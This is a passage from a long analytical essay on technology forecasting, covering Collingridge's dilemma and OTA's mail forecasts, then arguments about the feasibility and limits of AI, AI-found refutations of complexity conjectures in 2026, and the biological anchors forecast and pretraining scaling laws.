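Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this problem, so he advised governments to expect mistakes and choose technologies they could correct. A project is easier to correct if its faults show up quickly, it consists of many small units rather than a few huge ones, and alternatives stay available. For example, a government can learn from one small power station before building the next, but if it orders ten large reactors of an untested design, it has to live with any mistake for decades. However, small and flexible projects may cost more to run, and some technologies, such as railway networks, bring most of their benefits only at full size.

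Other scholars have tried to weaken the first half of the dilemma. Liebert and Schmidt proposed starting the assessment during the research itself. From the 1980s, researchers in the Netherlands developed constructive technology assessment, which brings designers, users and critics together while a product is still being designed, so that the designers can respond to problems as they appear. This requires less foresight, but it works only if the organisers invite the right people. The panel for OTA's mail report included telecommunications experts, a union man and a retailer, and OTA still missed the boom in advertising mail.

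The mail case also doesn't quite fit the dilemma. OTA knew the main effect about 25 years before it arrived, when the Postal Service could still have prepared, but it didn't have a reliable date. If Congress had closed post offices in 1985 because of the report, it would have done so just before mail volume rose by another 50%. The second half of the dilemma fits better, since Steiner is now asking Congress to change the pension rules or provide more money, and closing post offices is harder when towns have relied on them for generations.

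The Postal Service could have followed Collingridge's advice by hiring more workers on temporary contracts or leasing buildings instead of buying them. Those steps would have made sense whether mail volume began to fall in 1992 or 2007.

### Ethics about machines that may never exist

In 2007 Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher of science, objected to a habit he had noticed in writing about the ethics of nanotechnology. In *If and Then*, he described how writers begin with a mere possibility, such as a machine that connects directly to the brain, and argue that *if* people could build it, *then* society would face a serious problem that seems to demand attention now. A few pages later they drop the "if" and discuss the problem as though it were on its way.

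Suppose a device has a 10% chance of ever working, and a 30% chance of causing a certain harm if it does. The chance of the harm is 3%, but someone who forgets the "if" will treat it as 30%. Nordmann's practical worry was that people have limited time for ethical concern. If they spend it on incredible futures, they have less for the technologies that laboratories are already producing, such as new materials that might be toxic.

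The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that unlikely developments can still deserve attention if they would matter enough. A 3% chance of a catastrophe may be worth more thought than a nuisance that is sure to happen. She is right, but her reply doesn't help when nobody can tell whether the chance is 3% or one in a million.

I think most of these cases can be settled by how good the evidence is that the technology is possible. Frisch and Peierls warned in 1940, before anyone had built a uranium bomb, that one would probably kill large numbers of civilians. Their warning was speculative, but it rested on a reaction that physicists had observed and a calculation that others could check. An essay on the ethics of immortality through nanotechnology has no comparable support. Nordmann's objection is therefore strong against the essay but weak against their warning. A feasibility argument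 can't show that a machine will be built, but it can show whether it is reasonable to discuss the machine's effects.

### Reducing surprise

In a 2010 study, a National Research Council committee valued forecasting mainly for its "potential to minimize surprises" rather than for accurate prediction. It said forecasters should look for what would enable or block a disruptive technology, imagine several futures and give decision-makers more time to react. The committee worried that people who rely only on past data will expect more of the same and miss sudden changes. It recommended including people from many countries, as well as the young researchers who invent much new technology but whom many forecasters overlook in favour of established experts.

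In 1947, James Lipp warned how Americans would react if another country launched a satellite. Such a warning can be useful even if it doesn't predict when the launch will happen. A government that had listened to Lipp would have been less shocked when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

Preparing readers for what will happen is easier than predicting when it will happen, but forecasters can still fail at it. OTA's scenarios for mail in 2000 ranged from 63 to 111 billion pieces, and the actual figure was 208 billion. Readers who expected the collapse in these scenarios would have been astonished by the boom. The scenarios were too similar because the staff changed only one assumption in each and always assumed that electronic mail would spread quickly. A scenario in which computers increased the amount of paper mail would have been more useful than another estimate of its decline.

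The aim of reducing surprise also gives forecasters an easy excuse. Anyone who lists enough possible futures will have mentioned the real one somewhere, but readers cannot prepare for them all. Testing whether a list reduced surprise requires counting both the important developments it missed and the warnings that came to nothing. The council's committee seems to have understood this, since it wanted forecasting systems to keep their old predictions, compare methods and undergo audits. But few systems last long enough to be tested this way. *Popular Science* magazine's prediction market, which the committee mentions as an example, attracted more than 37,000 users but closed after two years.

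### Who does this work now

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 during a drive to shrink the government, although the law that created it is still in force. In 2019 the House of Representatives voted to give it $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. GAO, the federal audit office, has done much of the work instead. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a larger science and technology office and planned to increase the number of analysts from 49 to 140. Before that expansion, Blair (2013) argued in *After the Fall* that GAO lacked a board of legislators to set priorities, and that its much larger auditing business interfered with its assessment work. The National Academies also advise Congress, but Blair thinks their reports differ in character from OTA's because the process for producing them is different.

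Organisations modelled on OTA have flourished in Europe. The British Parliament has the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, the German Bundestag has an office run by researchers in Karlsruhe, and the European Parliament has a panel of its own members supported by a small staff. These bodies exchange findings through a network.

None of them appears to routinely compare its old reports with what happened. GAO tracks how many of its recommendations government agencies carry out, but that measures its influence rather than its foresight.

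## What could be shown in advance about the limits of AI?

Calculations showed that the atomic bomb and the satellite were possible before they were built, but no equivalent calculation exists for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A satellite has to reach a known speed to stay in orbit, but researchers have not agreed on any quantity that a machine has to reach to be intelligent. The closest argument that AGI is feasible starts from the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on about 20 watts.

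### The brain as an existence proof

If the brain is an ordinary physical object, the laws of physics must allow general intelligence in something of that size, using that much power. Birds were the same kind of evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible. But they didn't show how to build an aircraft, and engineers succeeded with fixed wings and propellers, which no bird has. No one could have worked out the cost or date of the first aircraft by watching birds, either. The brain likewise doesn't show how or when AGI could be built, what it would cost, or whether a digital computer can do what living cells do.

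In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) set out and attack the usual argument that a computer can, in principle, simulate a brain. According to this argument, the brain is a finite physical system, and physical laws govern how it changes. The argument then relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system.

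They accept that the mind is physical, but object that the principle is unproven. To use it, someone would also need the equations for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their starting state, which nobody can measure. They conclude that AGI is impossible because scientists cannot adequately model systems as complex as a person in a changing environment.

This is a good objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but engineers built aircraft without a complete model of a bird. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a machine trained on past data has no guarantee of coping when the world changes. People also learn from the past and have no such guarantee, so a changing world can't by itself rule out intelligence.

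### Copying the brain

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published *Whole Brain Emulation*, the nearest thing to an engineering study of AGI. It describes how engineers might cut a preserved brain into very thin slices, scan them with microscopes, turn the images into a model of every neuron and connection, and run the model on a computer. Engineers could do this without understanding intelligence, as long as they knew how each small part of the brain responds to its neighbours.

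The plan works only if details below some level don't affect how the brain thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels, from whole brain modules down to quantum mechanics. Most experts at their workshop expected the necessary level to lie between a network of simple spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell. The computing power required rises about ten-million-fold across that range. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore forecast that a human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough.

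Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reassessed the field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Mapping had made great progress. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes as the animal learns, so researchers also need recordings from living brains. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but nearly forty years later no simulation reproduced everything the worm does.

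These two studies are closer to a component readiness review than to RAND's satellite calculation. They identify what is missing, but can't guarantee that a manageable level of detail exists. They also cover only one design, brain emulation. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on text and other data, and building them did not require scanning a brain. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics, as Lance Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's AI had solved fewer than a tenth of the problems it was given, but this progress did not depend on brain emulation.

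### Four early verdicts against AI

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh classified AI predictions by what they claim and what supports them. A prediction may give a date or outcome, describe a scenario, set out a plan, or make a general statement about the field, such as that some method cannot work. Its support may be a causal model, a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or somebody's judgment. In this scheme, the emulation roadmap is a plan supported by a causal model, so others can check its steps separately. The best-known early attacks on AI were mostly general statements, and they were supported in very different ways.

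In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND in 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued on philosophical grounds that digital computers could not match some human abilities. A good chess player, for example, sees at once which part of the board matters, and a listener uses the situation to understand an ambiguous sentence. The programs of the time had to work through the alternatives by explicit rules. Dreyfus also noted that researchers had succeeded quickly with simple games and puzzles and then slowed down. He left open whether a more brain-like machine could match these abilities.

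Armstrong and his colleagues judged that Dreyfus's criticism had held up well. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for a computer to beat a world champion. Dreyfus was right that writing down common sense as rules would be extremely hard, but he mistook a weakness in one way of programming for a limit of digital computers themselves. Neural networks running on digital computers now recognise faces and interpret ambiguous sentences without anyone writing the rules.

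A committee known as ALPAC, led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, used measurements instead. In 1966 it told the American agencies paying for machine translation that the technology was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended research on language and on aids for human translators.

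The verdict was roughly right for its decade. The US Air Force began using a crude system for translating Russian in 1970, but good general translation took much longer. The words "immediate or predictable" also limited the claim to what the committee could know. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had made a stronger claim in 1960, using the example "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens to see that "pen" here means a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to imagine giving a computer an encyclopedia's worth of such facts. He had not considered that a computer might learn them from text, but language models now learn enough of them this way to translate the sentence.

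### What the perceptron theorems covered

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on the perceptron, an early kind of neural network. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This function is called exclusive or, or XOR. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the four possible inputs require:

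- for inputs 0 and 0, 0 ≤ *θ*
- for inputs 1 and 0, *w*₁ > *θ*
- for inputs 0 and 1, *w*₂ > *θ*
- for inputs 1 and 1, *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ*

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *θ*. That contradicts the last condition, so no weights can work, however long the training lasts.

An extra layer of units removes the problem. Let unit A output 1 if the inputs add up to more than 0.5, and unit B output 1 if they add up to more than 1.5. The output unit then subtracts B from A and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5:

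| Inputs | Unit A | Unit B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The book's theorems were more general than this example. Minsky and Papert allowed a layer of fixed detectors in front of the trained unit. They proved that such a network can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black points only if at least one detector receives input from every point in the picture. XOR is this problem with two points. But they had no such theorems for networks with several trained layers. They offered only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called for research to confirm or reject it.

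Many readers nevertheless took the book as a proof against neural networks in general. Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, separates the two readings in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). The argument is correct as a claim about what single-layer perceptrons can represent. The broader reading is that even multilayer networks could not handle complex functions at any practical size. This is a claim about how much computation such functions require, and the theorems don't establish it.

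In 1989 mathematicians proved that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as anyone likes. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the proof doesn't show that training will find the right weights. Researchers popularised backpropagation, a practical training method, in 1986. Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer networks was reasonable for the 1970s, when computers were slow and hardly anyone knew how to train several layers, but it turned out to be wrong.

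### Lighthill's explosion

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He found that the field's discoveries had not produced the impact its researchers had promised, and gave the combinatorial explosion as a main reason. As a program searches longer sequences of choices, the number of possible sequences soon becomes far too large to examine. A chess position typically allows about 35 moves, so looking ten moves ahead, five by each player, means checking 35¹⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, sequences. At a million a second, this would take about 87 years.

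The arithmetic applies to any program that examines every sequence, but programmers already knew how to avoid doing so. A program can stop exploring a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already found. If it examines good moves first, this cuts the total to about 2 × 35⁵, or 10⁸, sequences, which take less than two minutes. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out promising moves in Go, which allows about 250 moves in a typical position. It beat a leading professional while examining thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's Deep Blue had in chess.

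British funding for AI fell sharply after the report. Lighthill was right that the general-purpose programs of his time would not scale up to real problems. He also expected programs filled with human knowledge of one narrow subject to do better, and in the 1980s companies found uses for them. His argument, like the one in Buckingham's report on jets, was sound for the designs he examined but did not hold for a design that worked differently.

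### A claimed proof that AGI is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues made a claim that sounds much stronger than Lighthill's. They wrote that they had formally proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", so any AI built in the near future would be "at best" a decoy. In complexity theory, a problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of its size.

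They imagined an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of how people behave in them. Ingenia needs a method that turns these examples into a program of limited size that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. The proof shows that such a method could solve a problem that computer scientists consider intractable. In that problem, someone receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled yes or no. Either a small program can predict every label, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. Someone with Ingenia's method could find out by running it on some of the strings and testing whether the resulting program beats chance on others.

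In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy identified the flaw in the proof. Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, but in the proof it has to learn from strings with arbitrary labels. Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, since people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules. The same proof would show that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which computers can easily learn to do. Van Rooij and colleagues had proved only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

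To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method. Networks designed for images learn to recognise objects easily because their structure suits natural pictures, and a suitable structure may or may not exist for general intelligence. Guerzhoy considers basing the repair on some unlearnable part of human behaviour, such as messages encrypted with a secret key, but nobody needs an AI that can predict those. He adds that he has not proved the opposite, that human-like behaviour can be learned efficiently.

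Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the original paper. That year, van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* and wrote that the Sun would die out before anyone created AGI by machine learning. Even a valid proof of intractability would not support that comparison, because intractability describes how the work grows as problems get larger, not how many years a particular problem takes.

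Guerzhoy also cites the brain as evidence against such claims. If no physical process can feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then either the usual assumptions of complexity theory are wrong or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AGI is intractable by every route, but a weaker one to van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution had billions of years and did not learn from recordings of human behaviour.

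### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Most claims that a problem is intractable depend on unproven assumptions. The best known is P ≠ NP, the assumption that for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition is satisfied if at least one of three statements holds, such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true".

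With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, or about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100. Better algorithms need fewer steps. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record, the best general bound in August 2026 was about 1.307ⁿ steps, which equals 2 to the power of 0.386*n* and is roughly 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, researchers might lower the 0.386 further, but not below some fixed number above zero. A stronger version, SETH, concerns similar problems with longer conditions.

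On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. As Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time that grows roughly as

2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n*/√(log *n*))

for some constant *C*. As *n* increases, the multiplier of *n* shrinks towards zero, which ETH said was impossible. SETH implies ETH, so it is false too. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic published its own refutation, which an internal Claude model had discovered. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

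The multiplier shrinks extremely slowly. Leaving out *C* and using logarithms to base 2, it is still 0.5 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, so the old algorithm's 0.386 is better even at that size. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store such an input. The refutation therefore matters because theorems that assumed ETH or SETH have lost their support. These include limits on how fast anyone can find groups of mutually connected points in a network, though those limits may still be true.

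Two years earlier, Gasarch had written notes on why he believed ETH and two similar conjectures, which he later posted in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and he simply thought that none existed. All three conjectures were disproved in about a month. One of them, 3SUM, was that no algorithm could do much better than *n*² steps at finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers. Anthropic found one that takes about *n*^1.9992. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the work, even if each step takes no longer.

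Experts had not treated these assumptions as certain. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in SETH or several others, but that researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon. SETH lasted another ten years, and AI has since proved another assumption on his list, the Unique Games Conjecture. So an unproved assumption may be reasonable to work with and still be a poor guide to what AI can never do. Landgrebe and Smith argue that AI models score highly on tests partly because the answers leaked into their training data, but no refutation of ETH existed for a model to memorise.

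P versus NP remains open. The new algorithm doesn't help with many other hard problems, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues assumed something closer to P ≠ NP than to ETH, so refuting ETH doesn't affect it. Guerzhoy's objection is still the reason to reject the proof. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he hadn't imagined that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, though he still thinks P versus NP needs techniques that AI won't find on its own.

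Even a proof that P ≠ NP would reveal little about what AI can do in practice. It would show that every fast algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some inputs, but engineers already use programs that solve many real problems of this type with more than a million variables. Worst-case limits also apply to brains, if brains are physical computers, and people manage well enough by accepting approximate answers and working on familiar kinds of problems.

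Some limits on computation have been proved. In October 2026 OpenAI showed that the work of multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers need not grow much faster than *n*^2.25. In November it proved that this exponent is the best possible for arithmetic circuits, which combine numbers only by operations such as addition and multiplication. Gasarch wrote in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that such a proof had never occurred to him. The proof was possible because mathematicians can define the task and the permitted operations exactly, but nobody has defined human-like intelligence as exactly.

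## Did models based on computing power predict AI progress?

Researchers can count the arithmetic operations used to train an AI even without an exact definition of intelligence. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used that count to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People call the forecast "biological anchors" because Cotra used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much arithmetic would be needed. Cotra's median date was about 2052.

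### How the forecast worked

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford in each later year, and looked for the year when that would be enough. She measured computation in FLOPs, which are single operations such as an addition or multiplication. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train.

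For the requirement, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^*α*

*F* is the number of FLOP the AI performs for each second a person would spend thinking. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and she used ten times that for the AI to allow for less sophisticated designs. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. She put it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. *KP*^*α* is the number of training examples, which rises with *P* at a rate taken from experiments on existing networks.

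*H*, the horizon, is how long the AI has to act before it can learn whether it did well. A next-word prediction can be checked almost at once, but a manager may wait years to see whether a plan worked. A year has about 30 million seconds, so a one-year horizon needs 30 million times as much computation as a one-second horizon. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate of the computation required ranged from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones. Even 10³¹ FLOP is equivalent to 30 million years of experience at human speed.

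Three of Cotra's six hypotheses used short, medium and long horizons. A fourth was based on the computation a brain performs as a person grows up, and a fifth on the computation performed by all animal brains over evolutionary history. The sixth assumed that the AI would need about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra combined the six in a weighted average and left a 10% probability that all of them were too low.

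The affordable amount is a product of three trends:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI, multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a new method halves the computing power needed to reach a given performance, the same computers provide twice the effective compute.

### The number that was wrong

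In February 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the forecast with what had happened. Its figures came from the research group Epoch AI, via John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of computation, a success that meant roughly predicting the enormous data centres of the past few years.

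Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30% a year, but Epoch estimated 200%, a tripling every year. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while tripling multiplies it by 243, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 65 on this one input.

Effective compute as a whole grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. After five years the forecast was too low by a factor of (10.7/3.6)⁵, or about 230, so everything apart from algorithms contributed a factor of only about 3.5 to the gap. Some of that came from longer training runs, which the forecast had ignored. At the expected rate, the growth of those five years would have taken more than nine years.

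Suppose that effective compute starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows at a constant rate. The time needed to reach 10³¹ is ln(10⁸)/ln(3.6), or 14 years, at the expected rate. The same sum gives these dates:

| Computation required | Growth of 3.6× a year | Growth of 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ FLOP (short horizon) | 2034 | 2028 |
| 10³⁸ FLOP (long horizon) | 2047 | 2035 |

Cotra's median was later than any of these dates partly because she didn't expect spending to grow faster than the economy for ever. In the table, changing the growth rate moves the date by 7 to 12 years, about as much as changing the requirement by a factor of ten million.

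Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on programs that recognise images. By 2019, researchers could match the performance of AlexNet, a network from 2012, with 44 times less computation. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, so efficiency had risen 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could tune their methods directly for an image test but had no such test for a transformative system.

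Her adjustment accounts for only a small part of the error. At 68% a year, efficiency would have grown 13-fold in five years, still 18 times too little. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to the choice of task. AlexNet's test was easy, and researchers had already made most of the simple improvements on it. Later work found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main input.

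The figure of 200% is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they multiplied efficiency by about 44 in six years, or by 1.9 a year. If that rate also held for the largest models, Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have been too low by a factor of about 6 after five years, rather than 65.

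But Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4 needed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little or not at all in small training runs but much more in large ones. Progress at the largest scale could therefore have been faster than Patel and Han found. This is also a problem for the idea of effective compute, because if the benefit of a new algorithm depends on how much computation a developer has, a forecaster can't project algorithmic progress and computation separately and then multiply them.

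Nobody can yet check the required amount of computation in the same way, because no AI has been transformative in Cotra's sense. The lowest figures look wrong. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than that, and it did not transform the world. Cotra had expected this and moved probability away from the low end. When Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's version, it gave a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current expectations, but those expectations could also be wrong.

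### The critics of 2020 and after

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, rejected the method. He argued that engineers don't build things the way nature does, so the amount of computation the brain uses is a poor guide to how much an AI needs. He thought a new approach would probably make the calculation irrelevant, and that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones sooner. He was right that 2052 was probably too late. But up to early 2026, progress had come mostly from larger versions of the existing approach, as Cotra had assumed.

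The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the elaborate model depended on one assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. That assumption turned out not to be the problem, but nostalgebraist also briefly warned readers to distrust the forecast of algorithmic progress. Two years after Cotra, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also said that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. That criticism has held up very well. Cotra let readers change her inputs, but her own forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many people now expect.

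Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended the method in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The forecast still looks reasonable as an outer limit, but it was a poor guide to how early transformative AI might come, which matters more to anyone preparing for it.

Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022. The argument over the original date resumed when Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, complained that a 30-year median had guided the foundation's funding. One commenter replied that biological anchors was a bad way to forecast the date but better than any alternative, and thought its forecast was too late mainly because it left out AI speeding up its own development. Astral Codex Ten disagrees, since that effect had barely begun when Epoch measured the faster growth. Davidson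 had also added the effect to the model in 2023, and the median moved only from 2053 to 2043, so on those numbers the estimate of algorithmic progress was the bigger mistake.

### Scaling laws

Cotra's approach assumes that more computation reliably produces better AI. The best evidence for this is scaling laws, which describe how a language model's errors shrink as its developers use more computation. Researchers measure the errors by the loss, or log-perplexity. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains this measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these values over many words, or pieces of words. If the model always gave the right word a probability of 40%, the loss would be −ln(0.4),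 or 0.92.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, and also as a power of the amount of data and the number of parameters. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces their charts. For computation the rule is

loss = (*C*₀/*C*)^*α*

where *C* is the computation, *C*₀ a constant and *α* about 0.05 in their experiments. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so it falls by 11%. The next tenfold increase takes off 11% of what is left. The improvements never stop, but each costs ten times as much as the last. In practice the loss can't fall to zero either, because nobody could predict every word of a text, and researchers don't know where the floor is.

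A developer can use the law to predict a large model's loss from a series of small ones, but not to predict what the large model will be able to do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Yudkowsky remarked in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, without specifying precisely what they will be.

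Loss also measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for things like correct solutions to problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a later model trained to reason at length. The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also had nearly the same loss.

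In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress doesn't show up in loss. He compared newer and older reasoning models that had the same loss, using only models that anyone can download. Capability scores at a given loss rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable reasoning models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a perfect forecast of loss would still miss about half of the progress.

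### The fall in loss in 2026

By November 2026 Cotra was working at METR, a group that tests advanced AI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, if computation grows at a steady rate, the loss falls by the same percentage each year, so the yearly drop should shrink slightly rather than grow.

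In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI failed for two years to train successfully at larger scale, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The early figures fit this, since the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and hardly at all from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The "seven times" figure therefore comes from comparing a recovery with a period of near stagnation, and it doesn't imply that the loss will keep falling at the new rate.

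The measurement may also have exaggerated the bend. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden real improvement in the flat years. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation instead of date, which would help show whether OpenAI beat the scaling law or simply used far more computation.

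Capability didn't follow the same timetable. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI first released these models in 2024, while its loss was almost flat. When its loss did start to fall quickly, two capability indexes stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which loss doesn't measure. Someone who relied on loss alone would have missed the acceleration and later expected larger gains than the two indexes showed.

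Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he published Anthropic's own curve and wrote that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He warned that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

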